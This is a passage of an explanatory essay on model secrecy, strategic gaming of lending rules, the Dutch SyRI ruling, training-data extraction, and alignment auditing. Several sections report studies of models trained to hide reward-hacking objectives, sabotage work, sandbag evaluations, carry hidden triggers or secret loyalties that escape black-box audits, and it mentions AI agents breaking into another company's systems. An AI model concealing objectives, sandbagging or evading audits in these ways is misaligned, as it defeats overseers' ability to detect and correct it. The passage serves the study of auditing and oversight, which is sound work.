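Faults are also harder to fix in an opaque model. An engineer can usually fix a bug in ordinary software by finding the line responsible and changing it, and a lender that uses a short list of rules can do the same. In a large network, no single line causes the fault. The lender can retrain the network on examples of the fault, but this may miss similar cases and change decisions that were correct. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that securing AI is therefore more like biosecurity than computer security, because a weakness in the human body is also hard to patch.

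A researcher who gives a software company a few months' notice of an attack can expect most users to be safe by the time she publishes. The case for publishing attacks on a model already in use is weaker, because publication mainly helps attackers if the owner can't repair the model in that time. Keeping quiet doesn't make the model safe, though, since the fault is there whether or not anyone publishes it.

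Ordinary software mostly keeps its design separate from customers' data, so a bank can publish its encryption method without publishing anyone's account. A model's weights, however, depend on its training records and may reveal some of them. Customers' privacy can therefore be a reason to withhold the weights even when the lender has no commercial reason. Training data also complicates the reporting of flaws, since the researcher may have to decide whether to tell the developer, the owner of the data or the people whose records it contains.

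Knowing a model's internals generally helps both those who want to repair it and those who want to attack it. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how much less effective attackers would be without that knowledge.

### Attacks that need little knowledge

Attackers often succeed against a model whose internals they have never seen. An image altered to fool one classifier will often fool another, particularly if the two were trained on similar data. Researchers call this transfer, and it also happens with language models. Attackers can use a model with public weights to develop text that gets past its safety training, then try the same text on a commercial model whose weights are secret. Success varies widely between targets.

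The lender's scoring formula, 3·income + 1·savings − 5·debts with a pass mark of 15, shows why transfer works. Suppose a fraudster who knows none of this builds a substitute from his own loan records. His formula, 2·income + 2·savings − 4·debts, has the same pass mark but gets every weight wrong.

He wants a loan for someone with an income of $4,000, savings of $500 and debts of $3,000, who scores −3 on his substitute. The smallest change, by straight-line distance, that raises the score to 15 is to claim an income of $5,500, savings of $2,000 and no debts. The real formula gives this forged application 16.5 + 2 = 18.5 points, so the lender approves it. The forgery works because the substitute's weights, though wrong, have the right signs and roughly the right proportions.

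Transfer fails when the target uses something the substitute lacks. If the lender also flags applications that share a phone number, and the fraudster doesn't know it, he may use one number for all his forgeries and get caught. A secret check like this protects the lender for a while.

The premise that opacity keeps attackers from learning how a model works is also weak. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that information about a secret rule may leak, and that outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions. Outsiders can also share the work. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, cite a German project that asked the public to donate their data to help reverse-engineer SCHUFA's then-secret credit score.

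### The strongest case for secrecy

Some rules stop working once people know them, even if nobody breaks into anything. Hardt and colleagues describe a school that finds in its data that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school starts admitting children on that basis and parents find out, they can fill the attic with books that nobody will read. The number of books is then a poor predictor of how well a pupil will do. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no good parallel in computer security.

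Hardt and colleagues turned the problem into a game, which they call strategic classification. The decision-maker publishes a rule f that gives each set of features either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A person with true features x can present different features y at a cost of c(x, y). She chooses

Δ(x) = argmax_y [f(y) − c(x, y)]

which means the features that leave her best off after she has paid for the change. Acceptance instead of rejection is worth 2 to her, so she games the rule only if it costs less than 2.

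In a simple example, twenty loan applicants have savings of $500, $1,500, $2,500 and so on up to $19,500. The ten with more than $10,000 would repay a loan and the other ten wouldn't. Any applicant can pad her balance by borrowing from relatives for a week, at a cost of 0.5 per $1,000, so she is willing to pad it by any amount under $4,000.

If the lender publishes a cut-off of $10,000, the four applicants with between $6,500 and $9,500 pad their savings and get loans they won't repay. Hardt and colleagues would raise the published cut-off to $14,000. Then only people who really have more than $10,000 find it worthwhile to reach it, and the lender decides all twenty cases correctly. But four good applicants with between $10,500 and $13,500 now have to pad their savings to qualify, and the poorest of them spends 1.75 to gain 2.

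| Lender's cut-off | Cut-off that applicants expect | Wrong decisions | Who gets the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000, secret | None, so nobody pads | 0 | Nobody |
| $10,000, secret | $12,000 | 2 | Two applicants who won't repay get loans |
| $10,000, published | $10,000 | 4 | Four applicants who won't repay get loans |
| $14,000, published | $14,000 | 0 | Nobody, but four good applicants have to pad |
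| $14,000, secret | $13,900 | 4 | Four good applicants get no loan |

In the top row, the case defenders of secrecy have in mind, nobody cheats or wastes money, and the lender can use the natural cut-off. In the second row, applicants have a rough idea of the rule, but the lender still makes fewer mistakes than if it had published the same cut-off.

### Faking a feature and changing it

Publishing the rule does a lot of damage in this example because savings are easy to pad. Debts may be different. An applicant who pays off a credit card because the lender counts debts then has smaller monthly bills and really is more likely to repay. The lender gets a safer customer, a benefit it would lose by hiding the rule. Ghalme and colleagues point to Kleinberg and Raghavan's (2019) version of the game, in which effort can change the true outcome. But an applicant could also game the debt rule by moving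 her debt to a lender that doesn't report to the credit bureau.

Other features are too costly to fake, even though changing them brings no real improvement. A spammer who knows that a filter looks for links to malicious software could remove the link, but the message would then no longer spread the software. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and modelled the cost of gaming on the spammer's lost revenue. Their method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the estimated costs were partly wrong. The gaming was simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how real spammers would have reacted to a published filter.

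Their theory also shows what a decision-maker gives up by publishing its rule. If each feature costs a fixed amount per unit to increase and nothing to reduce, the best published rule adds up what a person's features would cost to acquire and accepts everyone above a certain total. A feature that anyone can fake for free therefore gets no weight, however well it predicted repayment before people knew it was used. Secrecy lets the lender keep using such features until applicants discover them. With more complicated costs, even a nearly optimal published rule can be impractical to calculate, because the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly.

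### How secrecy can mislead honest applicants

The bottom row of the table shows a less obvious risk. The lender has raised its cut-off to $14,000 to allow for padding, but keeps it secret. Applicants infer from their friends' experiences that they need $13,900. None of the twenty applicants has true savings between the two figures, so either cut-off would accept the same people if nobody padded. But the four good applicants who have to pad stop at $13,900, and the lender refuses them all.

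Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss the price of opacity:

POP = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the lender's rule and f̂ is the applicants' estimate of it. The first term is the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their estimate, and the second is its error rate when they know the rule. In the example, the difference is 4/20 − 0, or 20 percentage points. Small errors in the applicants' estimate lead to large increases in the lender's error rate because people who game a rule do just enough to pass, so they gather right beside the cut-off.

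Secrecy is certain to increase errors overall if the share of people whose results it changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate. It can correct a decision only if the published rule got it wrong, so the corrections can't exceed that error rate. If secrecy changes 20% of results and the published rule is wrong 5% of the time, secrecy corrects at most 5% of decisions and makes at least 15% wrong.

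Ghalme and colleagues estimated the effect of secrecy using 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending platform. They trained the rule of Hardt and colleagues on six features that borrowers can change, such as credit-card use and the amount requested. Simulated applicants then tried to learn the rule from other people's features and results. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples, and still by about 4 when they had 4,096, far more than most borrowers could collect.

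Secrecy also hurt many creditworthy applicants. When applicants had few examples to learn from, about half of the creditworthy people whom a published rule would have approved were refused. Ghalme and colleagues then used the platform's social network to simulate applicants who learned only from their contacts. One simulated applicant would have been approved if she had changed nothing. But most of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and was refused too. A secret rule puts people with few or unrepresentative contacts at a disadvantage.

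These results count specifically against hiding a rule that the lender designed for people who can see it. Ghalme and colleagues prove that a lender could learn a good hidden rule if it knew how applicants would guess, because it could adjust the rule to their guesses. They consider such knowledge unrealistic, because a lender that hides its rule can no longer tell how people will respond. They also found cases in which hiding the rule reduced errors. The experiment took the platform's own risk scores as the truth rather than actual repayments, and real borrowers may guess better or try less hard than simulated ones.

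*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a decision-maker who is still learning. In its model, applicants arrive one at a time, and each sees only past rules, as when universities publish last year's cut-offs. Applicants respond to a weighted average of those rules, in which each step back in time multiplies the weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is about 10 if γ is 0.9. In other cases, the factor depends on how many different kinds of applicant can make themselves look alike.

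This happens because the lender learns less from each mistake when applicants have tailored their applications to an outdated rule. However, the theorem describes the worst possible sequence of applicants, and a typical lender could do much better. It also doesn't cover a lender that hides its old rules as well as its current one. If the lender already has the right rule and never changes it, hiding it causes no mistakes in this model.

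### SyRI

The Dutch government made the gaming argument in court to defend SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), its system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Public bodies could ask the social affairs minister to combine their files on the residents of an area. An agency replaced names with codes and ran the data through a risk model. It then restored the identities of anyone the model flagged and passed their data to government analysts, who decided whom to investigate. The minister could keep a risk report on someone for two years, and nobody had to inform that person.

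Civil society groups and two individuals sued to stop the programme and, among other things, to make the state disclose the risk models and indicators it had used in two projects. The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), records that the state wanted to keep them secret because it believed citizens could otherwise adjust their conduct.

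That reason covers very different kinds of conduct. The law listed 17 categories of data that SyRI could use, including tax, property, pensions, housing and debts. Many of these records came from public bodies, and a claimant can't easily change what the tax office has on file. If she declares her wages because she has learned that officials compare her benefit claim with her tax record, she has adjusted her conduct in the way the state wants.

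Other indicators would be easy to fake. In an earlier Dutch project called Waterproof, officials used water consumption to check the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Someone who claims to live at an empty flat could defeat such a check by leaving a tap running. A fraudster who knew which files officials compare could also give the same false information for each. The state therefore had a plausible reason to hide some indicators, but not every part of the model.

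Secrecy also left the state unable to prove its own account of the system. The state told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree to compare existing facts and didn't predict anyone's behaviour. The claimants called it a dragnet that used self-learning methods. The court found that it couldn't check the state's description, because the state had disclosed neither the model nor its indicators and had given no other information the court could verify. The court accepted as a working assumption that SyRI did not yet use self-learning methods, but noted that the law would have allowed them.

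The court agreed that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government should use new technology for it. But it ruled that the SyRI legislation was too opaque and too hard to verify to justify the intrusion into people's private lives, and declared that its central provisions had no binding effect. Human Rights Watch (2020), which welcomed the ruling, took it to mean that the state had not convinced the court it needed to hide how the model worked.

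The state's argument was also hard to reconcile with human-rights law. The European Convention on Human Rights requires any interference with private life to have a basis in law, and the court noted that this law must be clear enough for people to regulate their conduct by it. The state wanted to withhold the indicators so that people could not adjust their conduct to them. The court left open whether the SyRI legislation met this requirement, since it had already found against the state on other grounds. A state can publish a clear law and still keep some enforcement methods secret, as police do when they don't announce their patrols.

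### Delay and cost

Secrecy mostly gives the owner more time, and it adds some expense for the attacker. Suppose the lender accepts one application per person, and a false identity costs a fraudster $100. Copying the three-feature score takes about 30 yes-or-no answers, so it would cost him about $3,000. That would deter someone who wants a loan of $1,000, but not a gang that plans to take out fifty loans of $20,000 each. Once the gang has copied the score, it can test new forgeries on the copy for free.

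The delay helps most when a lender can change the secret before attackers learn it. A lender could follow Kerckhoffs's principle quite closely by publishing how it scores income and debts and hiding only a few checks that it can easily replace, such as how many applications may share a telephone number. If fraudsters discover that the limit is three, the lender can lower it to two or look for shared addresses instead. Honest applicants rarely try to work out such checks, so hiding them shouldn't cause the mistakes that Ghalme and colleagues found.

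Keeping a large network secret is a poor basis for security, because retraining is expensive and a leaked copy of the old version remains useful. Its owner can still have good reason to protect the weights, since an attacker who has them no longer needs to send queries that the owner could limit or detect. But if a lender hides a faulty model, the fault remains, and outside researchers are less likely to find it before a fraudster does.

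## What an opaque model can conceal from its owner and its overseers

An opaque model used by a lender, for example, can hide the records of past borrowers, a fault the lender doesn't know about, or misconduct the lender wants to keep from the regulator. Opacity protects the records less well than an owner might assume, but it can hide faults and misconduct rather well.

### Why weights are not encryption

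Suppose the lender trains a language model on its old loan files, so that staff can ask it questions, and then gives the weights to a contractor. The weights are billions of numbers with no readable names, but they don't protect the files as encryption would. The contractor needs no key to run the model, which training has adjusted to produce text like the loan files. Training discards most of the files' contents, but some passages can survive word for word, and the lender doesn't choose which.

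Researchers have been recovering training text from language models since at least 2021. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recall that Nasr and colleagues got an early version of ChatGPT to output training text verbatim in 2023. Earlier studies typically reported low averages over randomly chosen passages, and AI companies facing copyright claims have cited these averages to argue that memorisation is a rare bug.

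Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead measured memorisation book by book, for 200 books and 14 models with public weights. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the text just before it, had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words) exactly. This test is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gives every correct token a 90% chance has only a 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, chance of getting all 50 right. In the same test on a novel published after the models' training, nothing came close to passing except the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

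On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in a large collection of pirated books, but the share varied greatly between books. The table shows how much of two novels each of three models could reproduce, counting a passage only if the model had at least a 1% chance of producing it. All three models were trained on both novels.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
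|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

The two Llama models are almost the same size, so size alone can't explain the difference between them. Popular books are probably at greater risk because the internet is full of copies and quotations of them. A lender's files may also contain repeated text, for instance if staff copy a borrower's details into every annual review.

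Companies that sell access to a model usually add safeguards against verbatim copying, but these don't always work. Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 and recovered 10% or less of the book in most of their experiments. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright. For *Harry Potter*, the best results were 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok produced the text without the researchers trying to bypass their safeguards. These models are now more than a year old, and the figures come from the settings that worked best for each one, so they don't show what an ordinary user would see.

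A German court has ruled that text memorised inside a model can infringe copyright even before anyone extracts it, so the weights may legally count as a copy of the training data. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues cited it.

There is also a limit to how much a model can memorise. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates it at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. At that rate, the largest model in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters, could hold 675 megabytes, or 2.7 million loan records of 250 bytes each. A similar test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter for a different family of models, at which a model of the same size could hold roughly 600,000 records. Both figures are upper limits, measured on random data. A model trained on far more text than it can hold memorises less of it and learns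 more general patterns. But a large model trained on the lender's 100,000 past loans would have room for all of them.

An owner who publishes a model's weights, or has them stolen, may also have released some of the training data. An intelligence agency that trains a model on secret reports has the same problem and must decide whether to treat the weights as secret too.

### Faults the owner doesn't know about

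Suppose the lender's loan officers used to reject most applications typed in capital letters, and the network that replaced them learned to do the same. The lender has all of the network's weights and can run any test on it, but has no reason to test for capital letters.

Nobody can say how many faults of this kind an audit of a real model misses, because nobody knows all the faults the model has. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and ask other people to find it, which they call an auditing game. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

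Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Reward models have biases, and a language model can earn high scores by exploiting them instead of giving better answers. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues built a model that does this. They first trained it on artificial documents describing 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to answers that end with film recommendations, and then trained it to exploit the biases and conceal that it was doing so. Both Marks and colleagues and the replication left a few biases out of this later training, and the replication's model exploited those too. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

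Four teams then investigated the original model without knowing what its makers had done to it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes the difference to access. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send the model text and read its replies. But this was one model and four teams, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much either contributed.

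Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that asking the model directly about its objective in that game had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions. Indirect methods did somewhat better. When auditors had the model write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases, and when they had it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. Auditors also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which a person can name.

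Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives a better idea of which tools mattered. In this later experiment, AI agents played the same game with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search engine were both key to winning. A single agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they might do worse on a model they hadn't practised on.

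The replication was harder to audit from outside. After the model's final training, neither of the indirect writing methods revealed anything, and automated questioning almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the secret. A sparse autoencoder did find a feature that activated whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding needless decimal places. It did so without being trained on the artificial documents, an advantage that the autoencoder in the original game had but an outside auditor might not. However, the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether it would have led a team to the answer.

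Auditors do better when nobody has trained the model to hide its fault. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of a Claude model, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its roughly 2,100 test conversations included clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were lost when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. The lender could miss a fault in the same way if it looked only at average refusal rates, even if its own files contained the evidence.

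### Conduct the owner wants to hide

Deliberate deception by a model's owner can be harder for an overseer to detect than an accidental fault, because the owner can train the model to pass the tests and often decides what the overseer may examine. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. Limits like these would help a company that wanted to hide something, though they don't show that OpenAI did.

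*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well auditors cope with a developer who tries to fool them. Sandbagging means a model does worse on a test than it could. It matters to overseers because some safety rules apply only to models that show a dangerous ability. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

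The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the activations. They classified one model out of five correctly and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two out of five right, which is still worse than guessing would do on average. The signals in the activations did point to one of the sandbagging models, but the distracting habits caused false alarms.

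Retraining was the most useful method. Retraining on a single worked example of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But retraining sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An overseer who wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, since retraining shows the ability either way.

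Lamerton and Roger studied models that secretly favoured one politician in rare circumstances and otherwise behaved normally. Auditors without access to the weights hardly ever detected this unless they already knew which politician to ask about, and even then no standard technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts. An automated check of the training data did find suspicious examples, but it became less precise as those examples made up a smaller share of the data. Lamerton and Roger didn't test methods that use the weights.

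A contractor hired to train the lender's network could also deceive the lender, by adding a hidden trigger that guarantees approval and selling the secret to applicants. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* reports that computer scientists have proved that, in certain simple networks, such a trigger can be practically undetectable even to someone who holds all the weights. Researchers don't yet know whether this is also possible in the much deeper networks that companies now use. A lender might still be able to remove a trigger without finding it.

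Inspection alone can therefore prove that a model has a trigger but can't certify that it is clean, because an inspector who finds nothing may have missed one. Auditors also need evidence of how the owner made the model, including the training data, the code, the logs of each training run and the names of the people who could alter them. In the lender's case, they would want to know what the contractor added to the past loans before training began.

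A dishonest owner can fake this evidence by handing over a clean dataset that it never used in training. The auditor therefore needs a way to confirm that the data and code produced the weights she is examining. Repeating the training would be a strong test, but for a large model it could cost about as much as the original training. Honest owners also have reason to keep good records and show them, as the Dutch state's failure to back up its account of SyRI made clear.

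### Are the tools good enough to matter?

A sceptic could say that overseers lose very little when a model's internals are withheld, because the methods for reading a large network are still poor. The largest auditing-game study gives this view considerable support. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation and won if any was right.

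With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the model's internals. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and put them to the target in unusual formats. The tools that did use the internals had mixed results. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had only mild training in concealment, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with stronger training in concealment. One tool, which pushed the activations towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the models then reported faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

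The agent was partly responsible for this failure. For one model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming tests. Despite this strong clue, the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles. A human specialist might have followed the clue up. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might also make better use of the same tools.

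It is also unclear how closely planted faults resemble real ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results from auditing games can depend heavily on how researchers trained the model, and that a tool's benefit may not carry over to behaviour that arose naturally. Interpretability tools may do even worse on real faults, because planted ones leave unusually clear traces in a network. But researchers often train the model to resist questioning about a planted fault, so tools that rely on questioning may do better on real faults.

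Even so, the sceptic's conclusion is too strong. It doesn't apply to a lender with two readable rules, since anyone who sees them can quickly spot an unlawful one. People with access to a large network's weights can also do more than read them. Taylor and colleagues got their best results by retraining the models, which an owner can prevent by offering only a chat window. The best tools in AuditBench also needed more than a chat window, because they involved choosing how a reply begins or dropping the chat format.

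A regulator shouldn't expect to learn much from the weights of a large network alone. In the auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, checking the training data exposed secret loyalties that questioning the model had missed. Still, methods for reading networks may improve, and an auditor can apply a better method to an old model only if someone has kept a copy she is allowed to inspect.

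## The case for explanations that an auditor can check

A regulator who opens the lender's network may not be able to work out what the weights mean. Her task is easier if the lender has given a reason for a decision, because she can test that reason against the model. The lender has to state the reason precisely enough that a test could show it to be wrong.

### What makes an explanation auditable

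An auditable explanation is one that an authorised reviewer can test against the model that actually ran. Before anyone runs a test, the lender and the reviewer have to settle four points:

- Who may check. The lender might admit the financial regulator and one outside firm, both under a duty of confidence.
- Which model they check. The lender has to keep a frozen copy of the version that made each decision, since a network that it retrained in March can't confirm a letter that it sent in January.
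- What test they run. It has to be one that a false explanation would be likely to fail.
- What result counts as failure. They fix this in advance, so that neither side can move the line after seeing the results.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system. They want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds.

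An explanation can be public, meaning that outsiders can read it, without being auditable. If a lender writes "we considered your overall profile", no result could prove that wrong. The lender could also give an auditable explanation without making it public, by sending the applicant a short letter and keeping the full reason in a file for the reviewer.

The reviewer can recompute a post hoc summary, such as a SHAP score of −6 for income, but this only confirms that the lender ran SHAP correctly. She still can't tell from the score whether the model refuses people because their incomes are low.

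### Testing one letter

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who has an income of $4,000 and lives in the north of the city. The lender gives "income below $5,000" as the reason, but its network refuses low earners only if they live in the north.

The reviewer first raises the income, which is the letter's stated reason, to $5,000, leaves everything else alone and runs the frozen model again. The model approves the application, so income did affect the result, and the letter would pass if she stopped there.

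Next she keeps the income at $4,000 and changes the other features one at a time. The model still refuses the application when she changes the age or savings, but approves it when she moves the address to the south. A low income alone was not enough to cause the refusal. The letter is unfaithful by the definition of Zhong and colleagues because it left out a condition of the rule.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, put a number on this kind of error. They treat an explanation for applicant x as a pair (R_x, g_x), where R_x is a region of similar applicants and g_x is a simple rule that should match the model's decisions there. In the lender's letter, the region is everyone with an income below $5,000 and the rule is "refuse". The local loss is

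L(E, f, x) = Pr[g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ ∈ R_x]

where E is the method that produces the explanations and f is the model. It is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. If 60 of 200 low earners live in the south and the model approves all of them, the local loss is 60/200, or 30%.

The reviewer chooses a threshold γ, perhaps 5%, and counts the applicants whose explanations had a loss of at least γ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this count to an average because an average could be the same for a lender that badly misled a few people and one that slightly misled many.

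A lender could cheat by making the region tiny. If the region covers only the applicant, the rule "refuse" matches the model perfectly, but she learns nothing from it. The reviewer therefore needs a minimum size for the region as well as a maximum loss.

She also has to decide how to treat padding, meaning stated conditions that don't affect the decision. Suppose the lender had written "income below $5,000 and aged 20 or under" about a model that refuses all low earners and ignores age. The model refuses everyone who meets both conditions, so the local loss is zero. But it still refuses when the reviewer changes the age from 19 to 21, so age played no part. A sensible standard might allow padding in letters, as Zhong and colleagues do, if the lender gives the reviewer the rule without it.

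Tests of this kind can mislead. If the applicant also had no job, raising her income would not change the decision, even though low income was a reason for the refusal. Changing one feature at a time can also miss conditions that work only in combination. The reviewer may invent unrealistic applicants, such as a surgeon who earns $4,000, and the network's decisions about them may reveal little about how it treats real ones.

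### The argument and its premises

The case for auditable explanations rests on four premises:

1. Some decisions must be open to challenge.
2. Whoever gives an explanation has an interest in how it looks.
3. An explanation that nobody has checked may be unfaithful.
4. Checking it takes access that the public need not have.

If all four are true, a trusted reviewer should be able to check the explanations for such decisions, even when the owner keeps the model secret from everyone else.

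Nearly everyone would agree that people who are refused credit, work or benefits should be able to challenge the decision. If the reason they are given is false, they will contest the wrong point. This is a reason to audit explanations of such decisions, but it doesn't apply to uses of models such as film recommendations.

To show why the explainer's interests matter, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg imagine a company that screens job applications with a model. The company wants to look fair, and it controls both the model and the method that explains it. They cite earlier research in which people manipulated common explanation tools to get the explanations they wanted. A company could also mislead people unintentionally by trying several methods and keeping the one whose results look best.

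Honest companies can send false explanations too, because post hoc methods such as LIME often misrepresent the model, as Zhong and colleagues point out.

The premise about access is the least obvious, since applicants might be able to check the lender themselves by pooling their letters. To test a letter, they need other people in the region it describes, meaning people who meet all its conditions. Suppose it lists 20 conditions, and half of all applicants meet each one, independently of the others. Only about one applicant in a million meets all 20, so a consumer group with 100,000 letters would probably have nobody to compare. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that smaller regions require more data, and they argue that the regions in models with many features are often too small for pooled letters to verify anything.

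This is a problem for the padding defence, which makes each letter cover as few past applicants as possible. A letter that covers fewer applicants reveals less about the model to rivals, but it is also harder for the public to check.

A reviewer who can run the model doesn't have this problem. The proof assumes that cases arrive at random, but she can invent as many applicants inside the region as she needs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only way forward is to appoint a third party with more access to the model than users have.

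Explanations can also speed up an auditor's work. *XAudit* (2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a confidential model is sensitive to a particular feature and receives an explanation with each decision. If the model is a linear score, one exact counterfactual would show her whether sex has any weight. The same counterfactual would let a rival copy the model, which is a reason to give the auditor fuller explanations than the lender prints in its letters. She would still have to confirm that the lender had reported the counterfactual honestly.

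### Would a simpler model or a test of behaviour do?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She makes the case again with Zhong and Chen, arguing that an interpretable model provides its own faithful explanations. They add that modern algorithms can find small rule-based models about as accurate as opaque ones, so the owner would lose little by switching.

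For the lender, Rudin is probably right. According to Zhong and colleagues, the most common models for financial risk scoring already add up separate contributions from each feature, and a lender can efficiently convert the simpler ones into if-then rules. A lender that wants to use a large network instead should have to show that the network makes noticeably better decisions.

But an interpretable model still needs checking if the public can't see it. The lender could keep two rules in a file, quote them in its letters and use a different model to make its decisions. Checking is much easier, though, because the reviewer only has to read the rules, confirm that they produced the decisions and compare them with the letters. Rudin's remedy also doesn't work for every kind of model. Nobody knows how to write software or translate a contract with a short list of rules, so people who use language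 models for such work have to rely on imperfect explanations.

Another view is that reviewers should ignore explanations and test what a model does. Such tests are often enough. For example, a regulator can use matched applications to check whether the lender treats men and women alike. Something similar applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a language model released in September 2026, monitors given only an agent's actions can flag many highly destructive ones.

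An action is less informative when it could have either an innocent or a guilty cause. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does badly on a safety test, which may lack the ability or may be sandbagging. Similarly, two of the lender's applicants may receive identical refusals, one on lawful grounds and the other on unlawful grounds, and neither can tell from the refusal whether an appeal would succeed.

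A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence that Astra was safe, partly because of this awareness and partly because it had little time for testing. Apollo could measure the awareness because OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning, and this is a good argument against relying on behaviour alone.

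### Imperfect tests and imperfect reviewers

No current method can prove that an explanation of a large model is faithful. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say a low loss is necessary but not sufficient, because a provider's explanations could closely match its model and still mislead people in other ways.

Still, a test can show that an explanation is false even if it can't prove one true, as changing the address did in the lender's case. The reviewer can also estimate how many false explanations she has missed. Suppose she tests 300 letters chosen at random and all of them pass. If 1% of the lender's letters would fail, all 300 would pass with a probability of 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the true failure rate is probably below 1%. This estimate covers only the faults that her test can detect, so it doesn't prove that the letters are faithful.

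The reviewer might leak what she learns. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. The test in the example requires even less access, because the reviewer only has to run the frozen model on applicants of her choice, without reading or copying any weights.

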